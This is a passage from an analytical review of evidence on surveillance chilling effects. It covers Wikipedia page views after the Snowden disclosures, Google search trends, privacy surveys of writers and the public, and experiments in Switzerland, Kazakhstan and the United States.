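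Whatever its cause, the spike added about 89,000 views to April's total. Total views for all 47 articles fell by 294,820 from April to May, so this one article may account for about 30 percent of the decline that Salzberg placed before the disclosures. If many of the extra readers came because of a factory accident, their departure in May is weak evidence of when people lost interest in terrorism.

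### Adding up unlike articles

Salzberg's broadest criticism was that Penney should not have combined the page views of the 48 articles, because they rose and fell at different times and for different reasons. Penney replied that most interrupted time series studies use totals, since fluctuations in single articles hide the general trend. He also accused Salzberg of choosing his examples badly, because the graphs Salzberg printed were for Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which raters had scored between 1.71 and 1.85, among the least sensitive topics on the list.

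Salzberg had picked them because they had the most views, which raises a problem for Penney. If reading about Nigeria makes hardly anyone nervous, fear should have driven few readers away from such articles, yet they dominate the total views on which Penney based his main result.

The published regressions make it possible to check this. Penney also analysed the 31 articles with the highest sensitivity scores separately. Because the regression is linear, subtracting the results for these 31 from those for all 47 gives the drop for the other 16. The table shows this calculation, using figures from Salzberg's re-run of Penney's model, alongside the comparison groups and desktop traffic to all of English Wikipedia.

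| Articles | Views in May 2013 on the trend line | Estimated drop in June | Drop in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 more sensitive terrorism articles | 955,000 | 254,000 | 27 |
| 16 less sensitive terrorism articles | 2,038,000 | 440,000 | 22 |
| 26 popular articles | 25.0 million | 1.7 million | 7 |
| 25 domestic security articles | 897,000 | 25,000 | 3 |
| 34 infrastructure articles | 583,000 | 13,000 | 2 |
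| All English Wikipedia, desktop only | 8,585 million | 1,398 million | 16 |

The more sensitive articles lost a larger share of their views, as we would expect from a chilling effect. But the difference is only five percentage points, and the less sensitive articles also lost more than Wikipedia as a whole. Either people became nervous about reading anything connected with terrorism, including the article on Pakistan, or something else reduced interest in all of these subjects at about the same time.

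For the most sensitive topics, Penney had better evidence than the totals. Among the 23 highest-rated articles, the median fell from 12,090 views in May to 6,864 in July, a drop of 43 percent. A median doesn't depend on one or two popular articles, so neither the ammonium nitrate article nor the "jihad" article can have caused this fall on its own.

### Comparison groups, summer and phones

The comparison groups seem to support Penney, since none of them dropped significantly. But Salzberg pointed out that their trends already differed from that of the terrorism articles before June 2013. Views of the terrorism articles were rising, while those of the infrastructure articles were falling and the other two groups showed no clear trend. The popular set included "Deaths in 2012", which had around 2 million views a month during 2012 and almost none soon afterwards. Penney answered that identical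 groups are rarely available and that methodologists accept a related group instead.

The estimate for the 25 security articles is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as that for the terrorism articles. Its range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 30 percent to a rise of 24 percent. The estimate for the infrastructure articles is more informative, because its range stops at a fall of about 17 percent, which makes a drop as large as that for the terrorism articles unlikely.

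Salzberg's point about the seasons was well supported. Six of the fifteen months from June 2013 on were summer months, compared with three of the seventeen before, and he found that the terrorism articles had significantly fewer views in summer. Penney saw "no basis to expect large seasonal effects", but Wikimedia's own witness, James Alexander, had testified that English Wikipedia's traffic dips in the summer because many people use it for school. Penney's model has no term for the season, so an ordinary summer dip in June 2013 would have counted as part of the chilling effect.

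The share of Wikipedia views from mobile devices also rose over the 32 months, from about 12 percent to 32 percent. If a student looked up "jihad" on a laptop in 2012 and on a phone in 2014, Penney's data included only the first view.

This particularly affects the evidence for a lasting chill. In 2016 Penney compared desktop views of the articles he studied with Wikipedia's traffic on all devices, which showed no significant change of trend after June 2013. Desktop traffic alone is the fairer comparison, and in Salzberg's re-run it grew by about 71 million views a month before June and shrank by about 20 million a month afterwards. So the reversal that Penney regarded as a sign of long-term chilling also happened, though less steeply, in desktop reading in general.

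Even so, the terrorism articles, excluding the one on Hamas, averaged 21 percent fewer views after the disclosures than before, while desktop traffic to the whole site averaged only 12 percent fewer. Penney's court analysis also included a regression that controlled for desktop traffic. When Salzberg re-ran it, the June drop was still 585,916 views and still statistically significant. This is the best answer to the charge that Penney mistook a general decline for a chilling effect, although 32 months of data are too few to establish how closely traffic to these articles follows traffic to the rest of the site.

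Changes in the news could explain some of the remaining difference. The government's keyword list dated from 2011 and left out Syria and the Islamic State, whose articles later drew about 300,000 and 600,000 views a month. Salzberg thought readers would drift away from any fixed list of topics as new ones came up. Penney replied that Salzberg had offered no evidence of such a drift, and that adding topics by hand would have invited bias. Both points are fair. Such a drift would explain a slow decline better than a sudden one.

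### Whether the effect lasted

Penney's data end in August 2014. Salzberg collected figures from July 2015 to November 2018 and found that average views were often as high as in the best months before the disclosures. Penney noticed that the new figures included views from phones, while the old ones did not. Phones accounted for more than 100,000 views of the Hamas article in May 2018.

Salzberg accepted the correction and scaled up the earlier figures using the share of mobile traffic on the whole site, which he admitted was a rough adjustment. With the adjusted figures, views in 2015 and 2016 were still at or above the level of 2012 to 2014, then declined somewhat from the middle of 2017.

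This rules out a permanent collapse in reading about terrorism, but not a smaller lasting effect, because views also peaked around major attacks in Europe and the United States, and nobody knows how high they would have gone if readers had never heard of the NSA's programmes. But anyone who claims a permanent effect needs evidence for it, and the page views no longer provide it.

Penney also cited interviews that Andrea Forte and colleagues held with Wikipedia editors in 2015. One editor had stopped adding certain references to the article on Edward Snowden, in case someone traced the name. At least one person was therefore still worried two years after the disclosures, but editors, unlike readers, leave a public record under a username.

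Together, the figures make a modest chilling effect in the summer of 2013 plausible. The drop came at about the right time, was larger than the drop in general traffic, and was largest for the most sensitive topics. It is uncertain how much of the drop was due to fear, because the summer, the aftermath of April's news and the move to phones all push the estimate upward. Even the part due to fear might not mean that people learned less, since Penney could not tell whether the missing readers had found the same information elsewhere.

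### How the case ended

Judge T. S. Ellis III first dismissed the lawsuit in October 2015 for lack of standing. An appeals court revived Wikimedia's own claim in 2017, so the case then needed evidence about readers. In December 2019, despite the evidence of lost readers, Ellis ruled for the government again, without a trial, because Wikimedia had not established standing.

Besides *Laird* and *Clapper*, Wikimedia faced a problem that a better regression could not have solved. It was suing over Upstream alone, but the public had learned about PRISM, the collection of telephone records and British surveillance in the same weeks. Salzberg pointed out that the drop in page views could not be tied to any one of these programmes. Penney agreed that a study of this kind cannot isolate every cause, but thought it enough that the news reports had mentioned the monitoring of international internet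 traffic. The objection matters a good deal to a court deciding whether one programme caused an injury, but much less to the study of how people behave when they think they are being watched, because a nervous reader has little reason to care which programme might record her visit.

In September 2021 the appeals court upheld the judgment against Wikimedia, ruling that the case could not continue without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

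## Google searches and privacy habits after the Snowden disclosures

Many people reach Wikipedia through a search engine, so if the Snowden disclosures made its readers nervous, they may also have searched Google more cautiously. The NSA's slides listed Google as a source of PRISM data. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared searches before and after June 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school, did not expect to find a change, but Alex Marthews, who ran an advocacy group called Digital Fourth, thought there might be one. Tucker described their disagreement in a letter that Wittes (2014) shared on the Lawfare blog in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

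### From "pipe bomb" to "body odor"

Marthews and Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013. About half the terms came from the same Homeland Security list that Penney used. About a third were potentially embarrassing terms, such as "eating disorder" and "body odor", suggested by people at a shared office for start-ups in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The remaining 50, used as a rough control, were the top entries on Google's list of popular searches for 2013. They stopped at 50 because "Edward Snowden" was number 97 on that list.

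Nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers each rated one search term on scales from 1 to 5, with about 20 workers per term. The ratings included how likely the search was to get them into trouble if the US government found out, and how likely if a close friend did. "Pipe bomb" scored 4.00 for trouble with the government, while the average for all terms was 1.55. Marthews and Tucker put every term above the average into the "high government trouble" group, which therefore included "flu", at 1.58.

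They then fitted this model:

search index = term + country + week + β·(sensitivity × after June 6) + error

The first three parts allow for the usual popularity of each term, differences between countries, and anything that moved all searches in a given week. β is the extra change in the sensitive terms after the disclosures. If "pipe bomb" fell from 20 points to 15 while "pork" fell from 20 to 19, β would be −4.

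### Five percent or ten percent

People quote two effect sizes for this study, from different versions and covering different countries. The 5 percent fall that Penney compared with his own result comes from the 2014 version and, according to Tucker's letter, covers only government-sensitive searches in the United States. In the 2015 revision, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker reported a fall of roughly 10 percent across all eleven countries for search terms in the "high government trouble" group.

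By 2017 they had extended the study to 41 countries and 523,340 observations, each covering one search term in one country in one week. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, who have since run a randomised experiment of their own, summarise the 2017 result in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* as a significant fall in both government-sensitive and personally sensitive searches.

| Version | Countries | Trouble with the government | Trouble with a friend, or personally sensitive |
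|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | United States | Fell about 5 percent | Little affected |
| 2015 | All eleven | Fell 2.07 points, "roughly" 10 percent | Fell 0.43 points |
| 2015 | United States | Fell 3.28 points | No significant change |
| 2015 | The other ten | Fell 1.95 points | Fell 0.51 points |
| 2017 | 41 | Fell significantly | Fell significantly |

The basis for the 10 percent figure is unclear. A drop of 2.07 points is about 16 percent of 13.3, the average score for all terms. It would be 10 percent only if the sensitive terms averaged about 20 points.

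Americans cut back mainly on searches that might get them into trouble with their government, while people elsewhere also cut back on searches they might want to hide from a friend. Someone in France who avoids searching for "eating disorder" probably isn't afraid of prosecution, so Schauer's theory does not explain this well. Solove's explains it better, because a record of the search might leak. Marthews and Tucker suggest that some people abroad reacted instinctively when they realised their searches were not private, but they caution that ten countries are too few to test such explanations.

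The foreign figures are also a reason for caution, because the published search terms are in English and Google had a small share of the search market in China and South Korea. The ratings for trouble with the government and trouble with a friend were also fairly closely correlated (0.64), which makes it harder to separate the two fears.

In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, a comment on the first version, the statistician Lumley (2014) called the change in American searches small but definite. He pointed out that the country presumably has too few terrorists to account for it, which would make it a chilling effect rather than deterrence. But he also noticed similar falls in other sensitive categories, and wrote that either something else caused the change or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn.

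### A share of all searches

Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends, a public service that shows how popular a search term is relative to all searches in the same place and period. Google scales the results from 0 to 100 and does not publish how many searches were made or how many people made them.

Suppose people in one region make a million searches in a week, 500 of them for "anthrax", and this is the term's largest share of searches that year. Its score for that week is 100. The next week, news of a royal birth raises the total to 1.25 million searches. The score for "anthrax" drops to 80, even though people still search for it 500 times. A score also can't be converted into a number of people, because twenty points might represent a few dozen searches for a rare term and many thousands for a common one.

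News can distort the comparison too. The 50 control terms were popular in 2013 largely because of events that year, several of which came just after the disclosures. The terms include *Man of Steel*, *World War Z* and *Despicable Me 2*, which reached American cinemas in the five weeks after June 6, and James Gandolfini, an actor who died in the same period. If searches for these terms rose, searches for the sensitive terms would seem to fall by comparison. Some other control terms, such as *Iron Man 3*, drew attention shortly before the disclosures, so the net effect isn't obvious.

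As one of several checks, Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect. This makes an ordinary summer dip, which Penney had not allowed for, an unlikely explanation. But the check could not have exposed the problem with the control terms, because most of the events that made those terms popular had not happened yet.

They also added the number of news stories about the NSA and Snowden in each country and week. The estimate stayed at −1.219 points for each step on the rating scale. This offers limited reassurance, because the number of stories in a given country and week is the same for every search term, so it can't explain why searches for "anthrax" fell more than searches for "pork". In the American regression the software dropped the variable.

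The study's best check used only the five weeks before and the five weeks after June 6. This excludes the Boston bombing and the Texas explosion, which probably raised searches for terms such as "explosion" in April. In the United States, the estimated drop per step on the rating scale was 2.00 points, close to the 2.23 for the whole year. The estimate is imprecise but still statistically significant. Outside the United States, the drop was 0.88 points and only marginally significant.

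In the raw averages, searches for the less sensitive terms rose slightly after the disclosures while those for the more sensitive terms clearly fell, so a rise in the control terms can't account for the whole difference. Leaving out the 50 popular terms and comparing "dirty bomb" with harmless entries on the Homeland Security list, such as "pork" and "cloud", would give a better estimate of how much of the difference that rise explains.

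In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 handbook chapter, Marthews and Tucker argue that the debate can now move on from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what should be done about it. The Google data support some effect in the United States, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing it, because the estimated size depends so much on the choice of comparison terms.

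### Switching to DuckDuckGo

People who were afraid to search on Google could switch to DuckDuckGo, which advertises that it does not track its users. Its direct queries rose from at most 1.8 million a day to 2.3 million within days of the first stories, according to gHacks' *DuckDuckGo's traffic surges after PRISM news*. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, analysed the site's weekly traffic from 2012 to 2015 as an interrupted time series and found a strong and significant increase, with a break in June 2013.

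Some of the new users may have come because they had just heard of DuckDuckGo. The company connected the first jump in traffic to a Bloomberg television interview on June 10. But the interview followed the PRISM news, and a burst of publicity alone would not normally keep traffic high for years.

People who moved all their searches to DuckDuckGo probably don't explain the fall in sensitive searches on Google. At the end of 2013 DuckDuckGo had only 0.4 percent as much traffic as Google, and some of that predated the disclosures. These people also took their other searches with them, so the share of Google searches that were sensitive would hardly have changed. For them to lower that share by 5 percent, they would have to have accounted for more than twelve times as large a share of sensitive searches as of all searches, which seems unlikely.

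People may have kept using Google for recipes and gone to DuckDuckGo only for searches such as "dirty bomb". Sensitive searches are a small part of all searches, so even a small search engine could have absorbed many of the ones missing from Google. Nobody has data on the same people's searches on both sites, so this remains possible.

### How quickly interest in privacy faded

Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, examines whether the disclosures made Americans more interested in protecting themselves. Preibusch used daily data from Microsoft's search engine Bing and several other sources to compare the three weeks before June 6 with the following 30 weeks.

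The reaction to the disclosures was small. In the first week, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. On the day Prince George was born, the share who searched for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points, at least 500 times as much. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 percent in the first week, then fell below their original level. Wikipedia's article on surveillance had more readers for a few weeks, but the number was back to normal by the fifth week.

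People lost interest even though the press did not. Google searches about the NSA fell fairly quickly after an initial spike, according to Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*. But in the thirtieth week, the share of new web documents that mentioned Snowden was still 18 times as high as on June 6.

The growth of Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, can easily be mistaken for a reaction to surveillance. Its number of users worldwide rose from under one million to over five million in the summer and autumn of 2013, which Marthews and Tucker mention as a possible response to the disclosures. But Preibusch attributes the huge increase in September to criminals misusing the network. In the weeks after June 6, Tor gained at most 15,000 users in the United States.

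Preibusch's findings don't really refute Marthews and Tucker, because someone can stop searching for "anthrax" without ever searching for "privacy" or installing anything. Avoiding a search is also easier than learning to use Tor. But the findings do suggest that people soon thought less about surveillance, and if people avoid searches only while they are thinking about the NSA, most should have resumed them within weeks. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports Penney's view that the dip in Google searches lasted only a few months.

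In the Google estimates, the drop for the whole year was slightly larger than the drop in the first five weeks. If the American effect had disappeared by the autumn, the whole-year drop should have been clearly smaller. However, the whole-year figure also includes the news of the previous spring, so it can't establish that the effect lasted.

### Writers who dropped a subject

In October 2013, PEN American Center, an organisation that defends writers' freedom of expression, asked its members what they had done because they thought the government was monitoring them. Its report, *Chilling Effects*, found that 16 percent had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, and a further 11 percent had seriously considered it. Sixteen percent had also refrained from searches or visits to websites on subjects that might seem suspicious, and a further 12 percent had seriously considered it. These figures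 come closer to measuring self-censorship than the report's best-known result, that 28 percent had curtailed or avoided activities on social media, which is sometimes quoted as the share of writers who censored themselves.

After reading about the NSA, one writer put aside an idea for a book on American civil defence in the Cold War, wondering how it would look to search for "nuclear blast", "bomb shelters" and "secret plans". Another still researched any topic, but no longer had lively political arguments on the phone with a very right-wing friend.

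PEN emailed the survey to 6,570 members, and 528 of them, or 8 percent, completed it. Members who didn't care about surveillance may have deleted the email, while the most worried may have been afraid to answer an online survey. If none of the others had avoided a search, the share who had would be 1.3 percent of everyone PEN contacted, rather than 16 percent. The true figure for members is probably between the two, and PEN members are not typical of writers, let alone the public.

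Concern was also a poor predictor of behaviour. Writers under 50 were generally less concerned than older writers, but 37 percent of them had avoided searches that might look suspicious or had seriously considered doing so, compared with 24 percent of the older group.

PEN later surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries, who again chose whether to take part. The Intercept (2015) reported that 34 percent of those in free countries had avoided a topic, or seriously considered doing so, for fear of government surveillance. In countries that Freedom House rates as not free, the figure was 61 percent. The gap is smaller than one might expect, but the figures are hard to interpret because they combine writers who avoided a topic with writers who only considered avoiding one.

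### What the public reported

In *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, Shelton, Rainie and Madden (2015) used a more representative sample of 475 adults, surveyed for the Pew Research Center between November 2014 and January 2015. As many people had heard of the government's programmes as in Pew's earlier 2014 survey, but the share of them who had heard "a lot" had fallen from about half to about a third, which also suggests that the subject was becoming less salient.

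In the earlier survey, 61 percent of adults said they would like to do more to protect their personal information online. When Shelton and colleagues asked those who knew of the programmes what they had done to hide information from the government, 34 percent reported at least one step. Most of the steps were simple:

- 17 percent had changed their privacy settings on social media
- 14 percent spoke more in person instead of online or by phone
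- 11 percent had avoided search terms that they thought might attract scrutiny

Separately, 10 percent had used a search engine that keeps no record of their searches, and 2 percent had used Tor.

The respondents' explanations fit several of the theories. One was reluctant to look some things up because a search "may appear suspicious, even if my reason is pure curiosity". Schauer's theory predicts this fear of being mistakenly accused. The fear had some basis, since 65 percent of adults in the survey thought it acceptable for the government to monitor people who searched for terms related to explosives and automatic weapons. Another respondent had changed nothing, at least consciously, saying, "I forget that I might be monitored, to be honest."

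Pew asked about changes people had made at any time since learning of the programmes. Someone who avoided a few searches for two weeks in June 2013 could truthfully answer yes, and so could someone who was still avoiding them when surveyed. The survey therefore doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

### Less inquiry, or inquiry out of sight?

If the 11 percent of American adults who avoided search terms had previously made an average number of sensitive searches and then dropped about half of them, searches for such terms would have fallen by about 5 percent, as Marthews and Tucker found in 2014. Both figures are uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the fall could have happened without a large part of the public being afraid.

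It is harder to say what these people lost. Some plainly carried on out of sight, for example by talking in person or using DuckDuckGo. Such changes can be a burden even when nothing is lost. A writer in the PEN survey described national security reporters who preferred to meet in person, which made the work slow and cumbersome. The book on civil defence is a clearer loss, unless its author later took it up again.

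A short reaction to the news fits Preibusch's data best, and probably describes most people who reacted at all. But a person who puts off reading about a symptom for even three weeks may see a doctor too late, while a student researching an essay could catch up after the same delay.

To find out how much inquiry stopped, researchers would have to follow the same people across search engines, phones, libraries and conversations. They would need permission, and the people who gave it would probably be those who least minded being watched. Preibusch's browsing data had this weakness, because they came only from users who had consented to share their history.

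## Experiments that remind people of surveillance

In 1975 the American psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo reported an experiment in which people gave their opinions on marijuana, some after being told that a videotape would go to the FBI. Possessing marijuana was a crime, but arguing for its legalisation was not, so anyone who toned down an argument because of the tape was holding back lawful speech. White and Zimbardo also chose who received the warning, so they did not have to account for other possible causes, such as summer holidays or a war in Gaza, as researchers studying the Snowden disclosures did.

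### Marijuana and the FBI

Two theories made opposite predictions. According to the first, people who feel exposed in a threatening situation try to blend in, so they should avoid giving their opinions. According to the second, reactance theory, people feel an urge to reassert a freedom that someone is threatening, so they should state their opinions more firmly and attack whoever is threatening them. White and Zimbardo varied the warning and the taping separately, which let them distinguish the effect of expecting a recording from the effect of a camera.

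Most of the evidence favoured the first theory. *Collective Action against and Chilling Effects of Internet Mass Surveillance*, a master's dissertation, reports that only 44 percent of the people who thought someone was monitoring them took a controversial view on legalisation, compared with 77 percent of those who did not. Those who believed they were monitored also showed more fear and inhibition, and tended to say "you", "they" or "people". Someone who says "people think the law is too harsh" voices the opinion but can deny that it is her own.

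The second theory may have been partly right, since people can say less and still resent it. According to Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), White and Zimbardo concluded that the silence came with more disrespect for the government.

The gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than the effects in most later experiments, but the threat was also unusually strong. It combined all four factors that Penney expects to increase a chilling effect: a recording, uncertainty about the consequences, a focus on the speaker personally, and the involvement of a powerful agency. Later researchers have mostly used vaguer reminders.

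A reminder of surveillance can also make people do more of something. In an American experiment reported in *Persuasion, surveillance, and voting behavior* (1974), some people received letters before a primary election suggesting that someone would monitor their voting. Turnout was 37 percent in this group, 32 percent among people who received an ordinary letter and 26 percent among those who received no letter. Not voting was legal, so the pressure was to act as a good citizen would.

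In a runoff election a week later, the letters still raised turnout, but the monitoring letters raised it no more than the ordinary one did. If the monitoring letters had made people more dutiful, as Foucault's theory of self-discipline might suggest, their advantage should have lasted longer than a week.

### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Festic and colleagues studied the reminders of surveillance that people come across in the news, which are milder and more common than the prospect of the FBI watching a tape of them. In September and October 2023 they sent internet users in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks, and analysed the answers of the 827 people who completed at least 12.

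At each prompt, participants saw a notification and then a news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, there was a 70 percent chance that both texts mentioned data collection; otherwise neither did. When the topic was abortion, for example, some people read about a new ban in American states, while others read about women deleting their period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data in connection with the ban.

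The participants thought the study was about online news. After reading, they rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and asked those who did to paste in a link to what they found. Some topics came with a personal question, such as whether the participant had had a Covid vaccination, and participants could reply that they did not feel comfortable answering online. The last two measures come closer to real behaviour than most survey questions, because participants had to do the search or disclose the information.

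Reading about data collection lowered people's comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points, about half the 0.36-point difference between women and men in the study.

Festic and colleagues reported the other two effects as odds ratios, 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 70 percent of people would be willing to search without a reminder (an assumed figure, unrelated to the 70 percent chance of seeing one), the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.87 gives 2.03, which corresponds to 67 percent, so about three people in a hundred would no longer be willing to search. An odds ratio of 0.77 would reduce disclosure from 70 to 64 percent.

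These effects are small, but the reminders also did little to make people feel more watched. To check whether the reminders worked, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "My every move is watched online", again from 1 to 5. The average was 3.69 without a reminder and 3.77 with one. The gap was only 0.04 points after the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between people.

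The experiment therefore compares people who have just had one more reminder with people who already felt watched, rather than comparing surveillance with its absence. Even participants who saw no reminder on a given day answered the question about whether someone was watching their every move, which is itself a reminder. Festic and colleagues think the full effect of dataveillance is probably larger than the one they measured. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the experiment, because people may have become used to most of the surveillance they live with.

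Oddly, the sense of being watched rose by 0.04 points while comfort fell by 0.17 points. About 80 percent of the variation in ratings of being watched was between people and not from one prompt to the next, so these ratings may mostly have captured a settled belief. If so, the reminders worked by making surveillance more salient. A woman who has believed for years that companies track her has no reason to change her rating after reading an article, but she may have tracking on her mind when someone asks for her opinion a minute later.

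The articles may also have influenced readers by showing them what other people were doing. According to Penney's theory of conformity, reading about women who deleted their apps should be enough to make some readers hold back, even without the mention of data collection. Testing a version of the article in which the women knew about the data collection and kept their apps would help to separate the two explanations.

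Reminders made some people more comfortable sharing opinions. The effect plausibly ranged from a fall of half a point to a rise of 0.17 points, depending on the person. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in six became more comfortable. Festic and colleagues call this a "warming effect" and suggest it may be the defiance White and Zimbardo had looked for.

### Comparing people with themselves and with others

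These are all within-person effects. The researchers compared people's answers after a reminder with the same people's answers at other times. A between-person effect would mean that people who saw more reminders over the six weeks were less comfortable on average than people who saw fewer. Reminders can have a within-person effect without much of a between-person effect, because someone might hold back for ten minutes after each reminder and be back to normal by the evening.

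Festic and colleagues found a significant between-person effect for searching, but not for sharing opinions or disclosing information. The result for searching (p = 0.031) is weak evidence by itself, because three independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Festic and colleagues concluded that people mainly react to the moment and do not necessarily change in a lasting way.

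But the between-person comparison was unlikely to detect an effect, because everyone had the same 70 percent chance of a reminder at each prompt and so ended up with similar totals. Over 19 prompts, more than three quarters of participants would see between 11 and 15 reminders.

Suppose each reminder lowers comfort by 0.17 points at that prompt and has no effect afterwards. A person who saw 15 reminders would then average less than 0.04 points lower than a person who saw 11 (0.17 × 4/19). Comfort differed far more than that between people in the study for other reasons (standard deviation 0.82 points).

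For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between someone who saw a reminder every time and someone who never saw one was 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. That range is compatible with no effect, with a series of brief reactions, and with a build-up several times as large. So the lack of a robust between-person effect is not good evidence that the effects of reminders don't accumulate. A better test would have shown some participants no reminders for the whole six weeks, but the researchers did not consider a separate control group feasible.

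The changes over time are also inconclusive. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last, more than a reminder lowered it. The rise could reflect habituation or growing trust in the researchers. But over the same weeks, people became less willing to disclose personal information, and the topics changed from one prompt to the next.

In the spring of 2024 the researchers invited 33 of the participants to group discussions. Most had not noticed any difference between the texts with and without data collection. This supports Penney's view that people can hold back without being aware of it, though the participants may have forgotten the texts after half a year. Some said they trusted the university and so were less cautious in the study than in everyday life.

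### A warning in Kazakhstan

People in Kazakhstan have more reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger online. In 2019 the government made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, although it was active for only about three weeks. In January 2022 hundreds of people died when mass protests led to fighting with the military. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested how a reminder of surveillance affects people there, in an online survey of 5,025 people in November 2023.

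One group read only the standard instructions. A second also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and a third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. Everyone then said whether four things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's war in Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could choose "prefer not to answer".

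The warning about surveillance raised the share of refusals on the three political questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on the question about working hours, so it did not simply annoy people into skipping questions. Only seven people left the survey after reading the warning, the same number as in the control group.

The table gives the percentages before Karpa's statistical adjustments. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard instructions and the second for the warning.

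| Question | Justified | Not justified | Prefer not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests for political change | 32.3 → 29.8 | 39.1 → 37.7 | 28.6 → 32.6 |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 29.7 → 29.3 | 38.6 → 36.5 | 31.7 → 34.2 |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 25.1 → 26.0 | 43.3 → 39.2 | 31.6 → 34.8 |

The protest question accounted for most of the effect. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant for sanctions and only marginally significant for the war.

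If the pattern for the war is real, it shows how a chilling effect can distort an opinion poll. After the warning, fewer people called the war unjustified, but the share who called it justified did not fall. A pollster who left out people who refused to answer would report that support had risen from 37 to 40 percent, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The warning raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa's explanation is that well-informed people know better which answers could be dangerous. In general, though, people who followed foreign media refused less often than other respondents, by about 12 points. Karpa therefore also suggests that people who follow only domestic media may already be so cautious that a warning makes little difference.

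On that second reading, surveillance has most affected the people who react least to a reminder. This makes a weak reaction hard to interpret in any experiment of this kind. It may mean that people do not mind surveillance, or that those who do mind have already stopped talking.

The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may be loss-averse about privacy, so that losing some affects them more than gaining some. He also argues that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance, but a few lines of text in a survey can't establish that. The promise could reassure only people who believed it, and respondents worried about the government had good reason to doubt that their answers were confidential. The survey company sent each payment to a phone number, and Kazakh law requires people to register their SIM cards with an ID. Karpa acknowledges that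 the promise may also have seemed less urgent than the warning because it was closer to the standard instructions.

### People with nothing to hide

People who approve of surveillance and believe they have nothing to hide can still censor themselves, as Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University found in a 2016 experiment. She showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Those who supported surveillance and thought the government was monitoring them were more willing to speak when they believed most people agreed with them, and less willing when they did not. Motherboard reports that conformity was strongest in this group. It was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance.

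Schauer's theory does not easily explain this result, since supporters of surveillance should be the least afraid of punishment. Penney's theory explains it better, because people who accept the watcher's authority may also care more about fitting in. But Stoycheff could not randomly assign people's attitudes to surveillance, and those who support it may be more inclined to go along with the majority whether or not anyone is watching. She said in Quartz's *research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* that much more work was necessary.

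Stoycheff later ran an experiment with 540 Americans, published in 2023, using notices like those on ordinary websites. Some people saw a cookie notice, which represented surveillance, and others saw a content moderation notice, which represented censorship. According to Festic and colleagues, both notices caused negative feelings, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect. They also cite an experiment by Joanna Strycharz and Claire Segijn with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands. In that experiment, the chilling effect depended on how advertisers collected the data, and it was more common among the Americans.

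In 2024, Stubenvoll and Binder tested whether teaching people about data collection inhibits them, as a cookie notice may. They taught some of their 500 Austrian students, most of them women, facts about privacy and others how to protect it. Neither kind of teaching significantly changed the students' behaviour, and those taught the facts experienced less of a chilling effect over time.

A lesson differs from a reminder in ways that could explain this. It may replace a vague worry with a definite idea of what companies collect, and both Schauer and Penney expect people to hold back less when they are less uncertain. It also need not come just before the student decides whether to search for something. However, 500 students may be too few to reveal effects as small as those in Switzerland, where the researchers had more than 14,000 completed prompts. In Kazakhstan, better-informed respondents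 reacted more, which seems to conflict with the idea that information makes people hold back less, but they had chosen to follow foreign media and probably differed from the rest in other ways.

### Why people report larger effects

Researchers who ask people whether surveillance inhibits them get much higher figures. Latzer, Festic and Kappeler surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users for a report published in 2020. Depending on the activity, 20 to 45 percent said they held back because of dataveillance.

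Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to several hypothetical situations, and he summarised the results in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?*. 62 percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics if they knew that the government was monitoring people online, and 78 percent said they would be more careful about what they said. 75 percent said they would be less likely to speak after a legal threat over something they had posted. 40 percent said they would be "much less likely" to speak after a legal threat, compared with 22 percent under surveillance, which is consistent with a personal threat chilling people more than a general one.

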